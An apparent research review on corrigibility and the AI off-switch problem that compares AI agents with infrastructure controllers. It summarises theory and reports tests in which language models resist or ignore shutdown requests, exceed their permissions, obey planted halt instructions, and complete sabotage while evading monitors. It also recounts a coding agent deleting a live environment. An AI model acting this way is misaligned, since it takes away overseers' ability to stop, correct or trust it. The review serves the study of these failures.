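An indifferent agent learns nothing about its goal from a correction. The off-switch game, which Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues introduced in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), instead treats a correction as evidence. A robot wants to maximise a person's utility but is unsure what the person wants. It can disable its off switch and act, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide. Let u be the action's utility to the person, and let switching off be worth 0. A rational person allows the action only if u is positive, so

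value of waiting = E[max(u, 0)]

Waiting for the person's decision is worth at least as much as acting, which is worth E[u], or switching off, which is worth 0. Suppose the robot thinks the action has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. Acting is then worth 2 and waiting is worth 6, because the person will stop the robot whenever the action is bad.

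*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that the person may not always be rational. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, which is better than acting only if e is below 0.4. A more confident robot tolerates fewer mistakes. If it thinks the action is 95 per cent likely to be good, acting is worth 9 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10e, so waiting is better only if e is below 0.05. A robot that is certain the action is good gains nothing by waiting and loses if the person errs at all. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves more generally that when people are not fully rational, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

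The main objection is that this uncertainty can shrink, or concern the wrong things. Soares and colleagues argued that an uncertain agent would still resist changes to how it works out what people want. Carey and Everitt adapt this worry into a small example. A person wants one of three options, numbered 0, 1 and 2. If the agent believes that its influence has shifted the person's requests up by one, it subtracts one from each request to recover what the person really wants. If the requests were in fact accurate, the agent gets every one wrong, and repeating a request doesn't help because the agent subtracts one again.

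Hudson raises the more basic difficulty that the robot must already be trying to serve the person's interests. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee this.

An ordinary controller never treats a human change as evidence about what its declared state should be. When someone adds two pods to a declared three, the replica controller terminates the extras without inferring whether the person wanted five. A controller that made such inferences would also have to estimate who made the change. In the earlier case, an engineer and an intruder each allow the same network address. Suppose the controller assigns an 80 per cent probability to such an edit coming from an engineer, and that keeping a legitimate edit has a value of 1 and keeping a malicious one has a value of −10. Keeping the edit has an expected value of 0.8 − 2 = −1.2, so the controller reverses the engineer's edit too. A controller that learns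 from corrections therefore still needs rules about whose corrections count.

### Shutdown instructability

In the off-switch game, everything depends on whether the person makes good decisions, and an agent can influence this. Carey and Everitt consider a highly capable chatbot trained to maximise the time a person spends talking to it. It could steer the conversation so that the person never asks it to stop, or open a new chat window after they do. Carey and Everitt define a standard called shutdown instructability, which has three conditions:

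- Obedience: the agent shuts down fully whenever the person requests it.
- Vigilance: the person requests shutdown whenever, given what they know, they would expect to be better off with the agent shut down.
- Caution: shutting the agent down does not, on average, leave the person below a neutral level of utility, set at 0.

The third condition closes a loophole. Without it, an agent could make itself so indispensable that a sensible person would never switch it off.

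Together, the conditions guarantee that the agent does the person no harm on average. Suppose letting the agent continue is equally likely to be worth 4 or −6, and shutdown is worth 0. A vigilant person stops the agent when continuing would be worth −6, so the average result is 2. If the agent hides the danger and the person lets it continue, the average falls to −1.

Carey and Everitt also show why guessing what people want is no substitute for obedience. An agent might manipulate a person into giving the wrong order, work out what they actually want and do that instead. This would turn out well until the person's values changed and they simply wanted the agent to obey. Obedience protects the person through such changes, provided the person remains vigilant.

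The definition is hard to apply in practice, as Carey and Everitt acknowledge, because developers would need to know the person's true utility function to check vigilance and caution directly. If they knew it, they could build an agent to maximise it and would have much less need for instructions. Methods such as having AI advisers debate a plan, or penalising irreversible actions, may approximate the conditions, but the guarantee requires vigilance with certainty. The guarantee also permits some manipulation, as long as other benefits outweigh the harm. For example, an agent could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power.

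The three conditions describe behaviour and its results, so they also apply to controllers. Reddit's autoscaler failed the obedience condition when Puppet restarted it mid-migration. The heater and air conditioner with conflicting targets make vigilance difficult, because the thermometer shows a steady 7 degrees while both machines work ever harder. AWS's DNS automation nearly met the caution condition in October 2025, since DynamoDB ran for eight days without it and lost only the ability to add capacity automatically.

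### Ranked safety objectives

Developers could instead make obedience part of what the agent is rewarded for. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, argues that a single reward cannot do this reliably. The proof concerns an agent that maximises its total reward over time, with each step's reward counting γ times as much as the previous step's. Its environment contains

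- a shutdown action, after which the reward is 0 forever,
- a tampering action, which replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice the largest genuine reward,
- catastrophic states, which people consider terrible but the reward function scores above 0.

Suppose the largest genuine reward is 1 per step, tampering gives 2.5 per step, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Shutting down is worth 0, working without tampering is worth at most 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, and tampering is worth 25. The agent tampers if it can, and otherwise avoids shutdown as long as it expects any positive reward from continuing. It will also pass through a catastrophic state to reach a large enough reward beyond it. Nayebi concludes that no single reward can satisfy all of Soares and colleagues' criteria for the shutdown problem in every environment of this kind.

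The conclusion depends heavily on the assumptions that shutdown has a value of 0 and that an available action yields more reward than any honest work. The theorem therefore doesn't establish whether a single reward could work in an environment without such an action. It also doesn't cover Hudson's agent, which maximizes only its current reward and so has a γ of 0.

Nayebi's alternative gives the agent five objectives, in descending order of weight:

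1. Wait for a person's approval before acting.
2. Keep the off switch usable.
3. Tell the truth.
4. Avoid side effects that close off future options.
5. Do the task.

The weights have to be far enough apart that success at the task can never make up for a safety violation. Suppose they are 73, 43, 42, 41 and 1, and the task score ranges from −10 to 10. Acting without approval changes the first score from +1 to −1, which lowers the weighted total by 146. The agent can gain at most 84 from the third objective, 41 from the fourth and 20 from the fifth, or 145 in total. It can gain nothing from the second, because an agent that waits already has the best possible score on it. Acting without approval therefore always leaves the agent with a lower total than waiting.

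Nayebi proves that in a single round, a robot following the best policy always waits, preserves the switch and tells the truth. This holds even when people make mistakes, and in versions of the off-switch game where the robot's uncertainty is not enough to make it wait. Nayebi cites a result by Garber and colleagues that giving the person more information, or the robot less, can make the robot less likely to wait.

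A similar result limits the probability of failure over many rounds, even if the agent has learned its objectives imperfectly. The proof requires either a discount factor γ below one half or a cap on the size of rewards, which Nayebi notes is common in practice. With γ at one half, a reward five steps away counts for only 3 per cent of its value, so an agent would plan poorly on long projects.

Calling the objectives separate is also slightly misleading, because the agent maximises a weighted sum of their scores. The agent in the impossibility proof also maximises a single number, but it is rewarded for different things. If the agent in this design could tamper with the sum itself, the proof's argument would seem to apply again.

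An agent that always waits for approval isn't necessarily beneficial. In one of Nayebi's examples, every action is harmful and a careless overseer approves all of them. The agent satisfies every condition on accepting correction and still does harm.

Google's AI Operator needs a person's approval for critical repairs, which is a counterpart to the first objective. A separate control program enforces this requirement, so it doesn't depend on how the agent weighs its goals. Truthfulness has no counterpart in a simple controller, because truthfulness guards against an agent that predicts how people will respond to what it tells them.

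### Corrigibility as the only goal

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks that combining corrigibility with other goals is fragile. In an October 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, he proposed training an AI to have corrigibility as its only goal, with no moral values and no wish to improve the world. Developers would reward it for behaviour such as willingly shutting itself down or giving up power.

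An agent that wants both to cure cancer and to be corrigible may find that shutdown gets in the way of the cure. Such an agent may resist once V, the value of finishing in the earlier condition, becomes large enough. Harms's agent would work on the cure only because the people in charge had asked it to. Finishing has no value to it apart from the request, so a more important task gives it no stronger reason to resist.

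Harms's proposal so far has weaker support from theorems and experiments than the other designs. Harms's main argument is that an almost corrigible agent doesn't protect its own flaws, so it should help its developers make it fully corrigible.

*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, a forum post, objects that developers will run out of visible flaws before they find the dangerous ones. Its example is a shipbuilder who can test a new cargo ship only on a lake. The tests will reveal leaks and poor handling, but the customer needs a ship that can survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Developers likewise test an AI while it has little power and has spent little time thinking about its own goals. If they train away each fault, they may remove the symptom and leave the cause. The post accepts that every repair helps a little, but expects the benefit to level off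 quickly. A builder who understands waves and corrosion can design for the storm, and the post argues that AI developers lack a comparable theory.

Harms calls the approach "extremely dangerous" and would rather slow the development of AI. The approach had no benchmarks or training runs at the time of the interview. An agent without values of its own would also have no moral objection to serving bad people.

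Of all these designs, this one is most like an ordinary controller, which works towards whatever declaration is current. The controller also has the weakness that worries critics of pure obedience, since an intruder with an engineer's password can direct it as easily as the engineer can. But the controller follows its declaration literally, while Harms wants an agent that acts cautiously, warns people about possible mistakes and doesn't manipulate them. To do all this, the agent has to predict the effects of its actions.

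### Preferences between histories of equal length

Thornley's proposal lets an agent keep its other goals but removes any preference about how long it operates. The proposal drops Completeness, the premise that rules out gaps in an agent's preferences. The agent has preferences only between histories of the same length, where a history is the full sequence of events up to shutdown. For example, it prefers a long history with four discoveries to an equally long one with three, but has no preference between a long history and a short one, whatever they contain.

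Suppose an agent collects coins and can spend one coin to make its shutdown less likely.

| Choice | Coins in a short life | Coins in a long life | Chance of a long life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the shutdown alone | 3 | 10 | 50% |
| Try to prevent it | 2 | 9 | 90% |

An ordinary agent expects 6.5 coins if it leaves the shutdown alone and 8.3 if it tries to prevent it, so it resists. An agent built to Thornley's design compares short lives only with other short lives, and long lives only with other long lives. In both comparisons it gets one coin fewer by resisting, so it leaves the shutdown alone.

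Thorstad reports that Cullen, Thornley and colleagues (2026) trained agents to behave this way in small grid worlds, where pressing a button postpones shutdown. They wanted the agents to choose at random between longer and shorter games, and to collect as many coins as possible in either. The agents learned to do both almost perfectly.

Hudson objects that such an agent treats surviving a shutdown command as certain even when the chance is tiny, because it considers long histories separately and doesn't discount them for being unlikely. If a shutdown has a one-in-a-million chance of failing, the agent may prepare for that failure as carefully as if it were certain.

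Controllers have nothing comparable to this design, because they don't compare possible futures of any length.

### The cost in performance

Thorstad argues that some designs meant to solve the shutdown problem impose a high "safety tax", or loss of performance, using the grid worlds as an example. In one of them, the game lasts two steps, long enough to collect one coin. Pressing the button adds three steps, enough to collect both coins. An ordinary agent presses the button and gets two coins. An agent trained to have no preference about the game's length presses it half the time and averages 1.5. If the longer game offered 100 coins, the ordinary agent would get 100 and the other would average 50.5.

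Cullen and colleagues' measure of usefulness doesn't count this loss, because it compares the agent's score with the best possible score for a game of the same length. Thorstad likens the agent to someone who refuses to pay taxes because they would rather have the money whether or not they go to jail. This person ignores that paying makes jail less likely, just as the agent ignores that pressing the button makes the game longer.

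Thorstad notes that Cullen and colleagues know about this problem and acknowledge that the expected number of coins is closer to what people normally mean by usefulness. Hudson agrees that Thornley's design can reduce performance, but denies that accepting correction must do so. Hudson's theorem implies that the transformed agent performs at least as well as the original until the first request for a correction. It may do better, because it can use for the task any resources it would have used to prevent corrections. The theorem concerns agents that make the best possible choices, so it doesn't rule out losses from imperfect training.

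Thorstad's example also combines two kinds of loss. If people want the agent to stop after two steps, any agent that accepts correction has to give up the second coin, because getting it requires delaying shutdown. If people want the agent to keep going, the loss is avoidable. For example, a warehouse robot should recharge its battery, but a robot with no preference between running for a long or short time has no reason to favour recharging if this only gives it more time to work. In the grid world, the trained agent still postpones its shutdown half the time, so it loses coins without becoming fully obedient.

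Other designs take up people's time instead. Nayebi's agent waits for approval before every action, and Carey and Everitt concede that the constant supervision their standard requires may be impractical. The delay may be worth it for a critical repair, but a replica controller that waited for approval before replacing each failed pod would be much less useful, because engineers rely on it to keep services running while they sleep.

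## What tests of language models show about stopping on request

Researchers have to test whether a language model stops on request, because it has no declared state or utility function that an engineer could look up. In most of these tests, the model is working on a task as an agent when a notice or request to shut down arrives.

### Shutdown in the middle of a task

Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) gave thirteen leading models a list of maths problems. According to Thorstad's review of the study, a model ran a command to get each new problem. Partway through the list, it received a notice that running the command again would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it answered later problems anyway. The three most capable models, o3 and GPT-5 from OpenAI and Grok 4 from xAI, resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

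The researchers then gave the models a clearer instruction to comply with shutdown. GPT-5 stopped resisting and o3 resisted in 2 per cent of runs, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72 per cent. Telling Grok 4 to comply even if this interfered with its task lowered its rate only to 67 per cent. The rate fell to 2 per cent when the instruction gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

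This is the grade of resistance called prevention, because the models acted before the shutdown came. It also meets the earlier test for foresight, because the models worked through the list normally until evidence of a coming shutdown appeared. But responding to a written warning about the next step takes little foresight, and the result doesn't show whether the same models would anticipate an unannounced shutdown.

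Thorstad finds the initial rates unsurprising, since the models had a task and no reason to think a shutdown would do anything except interrupt it. Thorstad also objects that the study covers a single harmless task, and that the problem lies largely with one model out of thirteen. The objection about one model fits the results with clearer instructions, but without those instructions, three models from two companies resisted nearly every time.

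BlueDot Impact, an organisation that runs courses on AI safety, published a replication with another OpenAI model, o4-mini. The model resisted in about 15 per cent of runs, although its instructions were to allow a shutdown "even if you have not completed the task". With only 100 runs per condition, the true rate could plausibly be between 8 and 22 per cent.

### Unclear instructions as a rival explanation

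Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, offered a simpler explanation for early results from the maths test. The models were told both to finish the problems and to allow a shutdown that would keep them from finishing, and nothing made clear which instruction took priority. The researchers built a similar test and ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each condition. They measured compliance more strictly than Schlatter and colleagues, counting a run as compliant only if the model immediately requested the next problem and so triggered the shutdown.

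| Condition | Runs in which Gemini complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority, with an explanation of how to comply | 100% |
| The same, but a newer model will replace the wiped model | 100% |
| Shutdown request arrives after the task is complete | 100% |

The explanation of how to comply mattered because Gemini sometimes withheld the command, apparently thinking that this was how to accept a shutdown. Some of the measured non-compliance was therefore a misunderstanding. With the clarified instructions, o3 and o4-mini never resisted in 500 runs each, so a true rate of resistance much above 0.6 per cent is unlikely for either model.

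In this test, "finish the task" acts much like a declared state. While problems remain, the actual state differs from the target, and the model works around whatever would stop it from closing the gap. Once it has submitted its answers, the gap is zero and it shuts down every time. Changing the instructions changes the model's behaviour, as editing r changes a controller's.

The models differ from infrastructure controllers in at least two ways. A working controller follows a new declaration every time, whereas Grok 4 resisted shutdown in two thirds of runs even when instructed to allow it. A controller also counteracts disturbances with actions its developers wrote in advance, but nobody wrote a procedure for the models to avoid shutdown.

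Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that the maths test gives little evidence of a drive to survive, though they don't rule one out. But the argument from instrumental convergence doesn't require such a drive, and a model that avoids shutdown only to finish its maths problems is behaving as that argument predicts. This is compatible with an explanation based on unclear instructions, which left the model free to put the task first. Instrumental reasoning then explains why putting the task first led it to avoid shutdown.

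How far operators can rely on instructions remains in dispute. If a model's goal comes from its instructions, another instruction can overrule it, and in Rajamanoharan and Nanda's test the changed prompts did so completely. However, someone has to foresee the conflict and settle it beforehand. An instruction might not overrule a goal that the model acquired in training at all, and neither study tested for such a goal.

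Gemini may also have treated the shutdown as part of a puzzle. This possibility appeared in its written reasoning in 33 per cent of the non-compliant runs without an advance instruction and in 89 per cent of those with one, which were fewer.

### Shutdown requests inserted into recorded work

Results from one artificial task may not apply to other kinds of work. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) turned existing records of agents at work into shutdown tests. Their program cuts off a record at a random point, inserts a shutdown request and has a model respond. The model can stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it, or first check a digital signature to find out whether the request comes from the authorised operator. The researchers counted a response as non-compliant if the model postponed, refused or tried to continue the task.

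They took 50 tasks or sessions from each of three collections:

- SWE-bench Verified, a set of faults in real software that an agent has to repair
- Terminal-Bench 2, a set of tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands
- SWE-chat, a set of recorded sessions in which developers worked with a coding agent

The requests came in six versions: a plain order to stop, an emergency halt from a human overseer, a production incident that needed the agent's resources, a scheduled shutdown, a cancelled task, and a warning that the agent had nearly used up its budget. The design included 63,000 tests across seven models and ten cut-off points.

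| Model | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Fable 5 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

These rates of non-compliance are far below those in the maths test, but a model with a rate of zero may not always have stopped. In some tests the model neither stopped nor attempted any work, often because its reply was empty or malformed, and the researchers counted these cases separately. This happened in 6.1 per cent of Fable 5's Terminal-Bench tests.

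Non-compliance in these tests violated the most basic requirement of interruptibility, that an agent's actions cease once someone orders a stop. This could happen because the agent itself had to carry out the stop, whereas under Google's rules for production agents the pause button is in a separate program. The non-compliance fits none of the three grades of resistance. The stop never took effect, so there was nothing to reverse, and the request had already arrived, so it was too late to prevent it. Each test also recorded the response to only one request, which is too little to show escalation.

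Most non-compliant agents on the two benchmarks kept issuing commands for the task without explicitly refusing to stop. An operator who watched only for refusals and postponements would have missed 83 per cent of the non-compliance on SWE-bench and 71 per cent on Terminal-Bench.

#### The task as a declared state

If an unfinished task works like a declared state, withdrawing the task should make stopping easier. The cancellation request withdraws the task, and it had the lowest rate of non-compliance in all three collections, between 0.3 and 1.1 per cent. A scheduled shutdown leaves the task in place, and its rate on Terminal-Bench was 6.4 per cent. These results support the comparison only modestly, because the requests differ in several other ways. In a smaller set of tests without signatures, the emergency halt had the lowest rate instead.

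The timing of non-compliance fits a controller less well. A controller of the kind in the earlier models pushes less as the error shrinks, so resistance should fade as an agent approaches the end of its task. On SWE-bench it rose from 0.3 per cent in the first tenth of the record to 1.2 per cent in the last, and more of the later responses gave near-completion as a reason to continue. It fell toward the end on Terminal-Bench, mainly because fewer responses from Qwen called the request suspicious. (A position in the record is only a rough guide to how much work remains.)

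In 12 to 26 per cent of non-compliant responses, depending on the collection, the agents put the task ahead of the request. In others, they misread the request. After one budget warning that included an order to stop, Kimi responded, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". Such misreadings support Rajamanoharan and Nanda's emphasis on clarity, but the agents' explanations may not reflect what caused their behaviour. On SWE-bench, the agents gave no explanation in about half of their non-compliant responses.

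#### Genuine and forged requests

A model has trouble telling whether a shutdown request came from its operator or from someone who planted it in a file, just as the controller couldn't tell an engineer from an intruder. Biyani and colleagues studied this by sending the same six requests without a signature or any way to check one. In further tests, they hid an emergency halt request in files and query results that the agents read while working. The correct response to these planted requests was to keep working.

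The next table gives the Terminal-Bench results, counting every response other than a stop as a failure to stop.

| Model | Failed to stop, signature available | Failed to stop, no signature | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 26.1% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 5.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.2% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
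| Grok 4.6 | 0.6% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 6.1% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Six of the seven models stopped more reliably when they could check a signature. The seventh, DeepSeek, stopped much less reliably, largely because it often replied without either stopping or doing any work. Biyani and colleagues' own comparison makes the signature look more helpful, because they count such replies as non-compliance only in the tests without signatures.

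Without signatures, Gemini, Grok and GPT-5.6 Sol stopped most readily for planted requests and were also among the most likely to obey genuine ones. Qwen and Fable 5 ignored nearly all the planted requests but also missed many genuine ones. DeepSeek did fairly well at ignoring planted requests and obeying genuine ones, so the trade-off between the two isn't strict.

An agent can still put its task ahead of a request when a signature establishes who sent it. In SWE-chat, 61 per cent of the non-compliant responses came after the agent had received confirmation that the signature was valid. On SWE-bench, Kimi confirmed a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because it hadn't yet submitted a finished repair, so doubt about the sender can't explain cases like this one.

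Some of the apparent defiance in SWE-chat was confusion about the controls. In nearly a fifth of the non-compliant responses that the researchers could classify, the agent agreed to stop but chose the command for postponing. Among such responses to the plain order to stop, the share was 46 per cent. That order also produced Qwen's highest rate of non-compliance in SWE-chat, 18 per cent, which probably overstates how often Qwen resisted stopping.

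#### How far the results extend

Compliance varies widely between models, even within one company. Biyani and colleagues gave 19 models the plain, unsigned order to stop on SWE-bench. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 failed to comply in 44 per cent of tests, while its Opus 5 and Fable 5 always complied. Qwen 3.5 9B, a small model, had the highest failure rate, at 78 per cent. In the maths test the most capable models had resisted most, so the two studies together show no clear trend with capability.

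Models may also behave differently if they recognise a test. Biyani and colleagues had two other language models estimate the probability that each transcript came from an evaluation. The average was 0.95 for SWE-bench and 0.98 for Terminal-Bench, but 0.79 for SWE-chat. The judges gave transcripts from real use an average of 0.81, so they rated the SWE-chat tests about as realistic as actual work. These estimates don't show whether the tested models recognised that they were being tested.

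The larger gap is that an agent would score as fully compliant in ShutdownMod if it manipulated its operator into never requesting a shutdown. Biyani and colleagues propose putting the shutdown mechanism within the agent's reach, as the maths test did, and testing models deliberately trained to pursue harmful goals.

### Results from newer models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) dates Fable 5 to June 2026. In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a successor to GPT-5.6 Sol. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

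Another of the company's tests gives a model a difficult or impossible task and measures whether it goes beyond what it has permission to do. OpenAI reports that Sol, without the safeguards used in its products, exceeded its authorised target in 48 per cent of cases and Astra in none. As in the maths test, the model may be able to succeed only by breaking a limit, but this limit concerns where the model may act, not whether it must stop.

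Sol's results suggest that an agent can reliably stop when asked and still exceed its permissions. It complied with nearly every shutdown request in ShutdownMod, yet went beyond its permissions in almost half of OpenAI's cases. The tasks were very different, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Still, a good record of stopping on request is weak evidence that an agent will respect other limits, and Astra's zero on the permissions test doesn't establish how it responds to a request to stop.

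Someone must also notice that a model needs to be stopped before they can ask it to stop. OpenAI monitors Astra's internal work with a system that alerts people who can halt it. When researchers told Astra to evade such monitors in adversarial tests, it sometimes completed sabotage tasks undetected. OpenAI considers Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than Sol's, but it also finds Astra less likely to break security and safety rules. The company cautions that even if it observes no failures in its alignment tests, Astra may not be reliable in other settings.

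### Amazon's Kiro incident

An agent can also do damage when nobody has asked it to stop. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, had caused a 13-hour interruption at AWS in mid-December 2025. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, four people familiar with the matter said engineers had let Kiro change a system that customers use. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The outage mainly affected China, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

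Amazon disputed this account in a public reply. It blamed user error, a role with the wrong access permissions, and argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It said the interruption was brief, affected only a tool for tracking AWS spending in one of the company's 39 regions, and led no customers to contact Amazon. It also called the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false."

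The incident is an example of Kiro making a drastic repair rather than resisting correction. Engineers had allowed Kiro to make changes, and the reported damage came from the change it made, not from ignoring an order to stop or undoing a human fix.

A replica controller routinely deletes and recreates its pods, which are interchangeable and take seconds to replace. This is a poor way to repair an environment that customers are using, because they lose access until the new one is ready. A goal that specifies only the final state doesn't distinguish between a small repair and a complete rebuild.

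Amazon's explanation and the newspaper's can both be right, because Kiro chose what to delete and its permissions allowed the deletion. Narrower permissions or a more cautious choice could have prevented the outage. As Amazon argues, a person with the same permissions could have made the same mistake, but we can't infer from this how likely an engineer would have been to choose a complete rebuild.

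Willingness to stop on request might not have helped either, because a deletion can finish before anyone notices it. Amazon has since required peer review for access to production systems, so a second person can object before any change begins.

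## How far results about controllers apply to capable agents

A replica controller repairs a service by deleting and recreating pods, and Kiro reportedly tried to fix a customer system the same way. Resemblances like this make it tempting to predict how capable AI agents will respond to correction from the way controllers do. The prediction rests on an argument with four premises:

1. Controllers observably resist correction.
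2. They do so because they use feedback to hold a fixed target.
3. Capable agents share this structure.
4. The structure has similar effects in agents with greater abilities.

The argument requires all four premises to be true. If each premise had an 80 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true would be 41 per cent. Even if the argument fails, agents might resist correction for reasons unrelated to controllers, such as an incentive to prevent corrections that would lower their expected score.

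### Whether controllers resist correction

Resistance is observable when someone with authority changes a system and the system itself then reverses the change. Puppet did this at Reddit, and so did Red Hat's operator program when it overwrote the autoscaler's limits. This definition depends on who had authority, but not on what happens inside the system.

Defining resistance to correction as undoing what people do to a system may be too broad. A door with a spring closer meets that definition, but studying one would probably teach us little about AI. Controllers differ from the spring mainly in that they can restore a system from many states and by several kinds of action.

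A more serious objection is that controllers are easy to correct when people make the correction in the right place. An engineer who changes r from three to five gets five replicas. On this view, Reddit's engineers used the wrong control.

But finding the right control is part of correcting a system. The Pipelines users edited a setting that the autoscaler followed, but a higher layer overwrote it. During an outage, engineers may not have time to search for the highest declared state that covers their change. The premise therefore holds for direct fixes and edits at the wrong layer but not for correction in general, which limits what anyone can infer from it about agents.

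### Feedback as the cause

Argo CD provides good evidence that feedback causes the reversals. Its self-healing setting changes only how the program responds to a difference between actual and declared state, and turning it on makes the program reverse direct fixes.

However, feedback explains fewer of the incidents than one might expect. Among the large outages described earlier, only Reddit's began with a controller reversing a deliberate human action. AWS's 2025 DNS failure came from an outdated check and a case the code could not handle. In the 2011 storage outage, nodes were repairing damage that mostly did not exist.

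Both the feedback loop and the organisation's planning contributed to Reddit's outage. The engineers' plan had no step for Puppet, and a better plan would have prevented the outage, but the missing step mattered only because Puppet kept checking. Both causes could carry over to AI agents. A company may forget which program restarts its agents, just as it may with its autoscaler.

### Whether capable agents have the same structure

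Some language models already do a controller's job. *Narrow and Deep* (2026) describes an agent in charge of an industrial climate chamber. In one task, it had to raise the dew point of the air leaving the chamber into the range from −24 to −21 °C. Every ten minutes, a separate program prompted the agent to continue, so the agent repeatedly checked the chamber, compared the dew point with the target range and acted.

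The agent closely resembled a controller, but the separate program produced the repetition. The agent could end a run by declaring the task complete, whereas a thermostat never finishes. A safety layer let the agent change only one particular setting per run without telling it which one, so the agent had to find out from refusals. Five refusals in a row ended the run. Much of what makes a controller persistent, and much of what limits it, was therefore outside the model.

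#### The same target with different results

If a target and feedback were enough to explain an agent's behaviour, different agents with the same target would act alike. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gave language models an autoscaler's job on a real Kubernetes cluster. Each agent had to keep a service's response time below 50 milliseconds, adding replicas when load rose and removing them when it fell. Each model did the task ten times.

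| Model | Runs with more replicas than needed | Replicas created in all ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 20 |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 38 |
| o4-mini | 60% | 32 |
| Qwen3 32B, with reasoning | 80% | 38 |
| Qwen3 32B, without reasoning | 100% | 44 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 100% | 66 |

GPT-4o created too many replicas in only one run, but that run must have produced more than ten. Zhang and colleagues call this self-replication because the service was the agent's own, although the agents used the ordinary command for scaling a service. These models date from 2024 and 2025 and are a poor guide to current ones. The spread between their results still counts against the premise because it came from the models. The target and the type of measurement were the same throughout.

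Controllers with the same target also differ, for example in how hard they push for a given error, and a defender of the premise can fairly point this out. But an engineer can predict what a controller will do by reading the value of k in its settings, whereas nobody could have predicted the results in the table from the agents' instructions.

#### Explicit and learned goals

A controller's goal is a value in a record that an engineer can open. An agent's goal may come partly from its instructions and partly from training, and the part from training has no such record. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that there is no established way to reliably attribute goals to agents. The study compared the moves of a language model trying to reach a goal in a grid world with the best possible moves, then used probes, which are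 small programs trained to extract information from a model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map with the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, and the agent's actions were broadly consistent with that map.

This is progress, but the researchers had chosen the goal and knew what to look for. When nobody knows the goal, an explanation can become circular. Observers see an agent undo a change, infer that it has a target the change violated, and then cite that target to explain the reversal. Engineers using Argo CD avoid this circularity by reading the declaration in Git.

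Changing an agent's goal through instructions is also less dependable than changing a controller's settings. In a variation of the load-balancing test, Zhang and colleagues forbade the agents to use cluster resources. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped adding replicas, and o4-mini added them in 20 per cent of runs, down from 90 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4 still added them in every run, and Qwen3 32B without reasoning did so in 90 per cent. The ban conflicted with the task, so an agent that ignored it may have been resolving the contradiction. Whoever writes a controller's code decides in advance which of two conflicting settings takes precedence, whereas in this test the outcome depended on the model.

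#### Whether language models hold a fixed goal

Language models may not have goals stable enough to defend. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes goal drift, in which a temporary subgoal takes over from the overall task. In a typical case, an agent keeps searching a topic after finding what it needed. In a team of agents, one that checks answers may reject answers that already satisfy the task.

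Recent models seem better at keeping to a goal, within limits. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) reports that agents told to maximise profits for a fictional hedge fund in a simulated stock market largely did so under pressure to abandon that goal. But when their context contained the record of a weaker agent that had drifted, they often drifted too and failed to correct course. A replica controller that takes over from a faulty one avoids this problem because it reads the declared number of replicas afresh.

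An agent that has drifted may still use feedback to pursue the wrong target, so drift weakens the premise less than it first appears to. The checking agent that rejects good answers is much like a controller whose declared state someone has set too strictly. A target also doesn't have to last long to cause trouble. Argo CD reverses a direct fix in about five seconds, so an agent that holds a goal for one afternoon has plenty of time to undo a correction.

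Fixing agents' tendency to drift from their goals would also remove a limit on the harm they can do. *Inherited Goal Drift* points out that the risk from deception and manipulation is currently limited because agents can't pursue goals steadily over long periods. Developers want agents that stay on task for days, and if they succeed, the comparison with controllers will become more accurate.

The premise is therefore plausible for an agent with an explicit task, regular measurements and a program that keeps prompting it. The premise is mostly metaphorical when applied to an agent in open-ended conversation, which has no measurement to compare with a target.

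### Whether greater ability changes the effects

Users sometimes edit code while a coding agent is working on it, which is close to a direct fix. In *SWE-Touch* (2026), these edits conflicted with the agent's task. The paper examined runs that failed after such an edit although the agent had solved the same task without it. In 63.3 per cent of them, the finished code still contained the conflicting behaviour from the user's edit.

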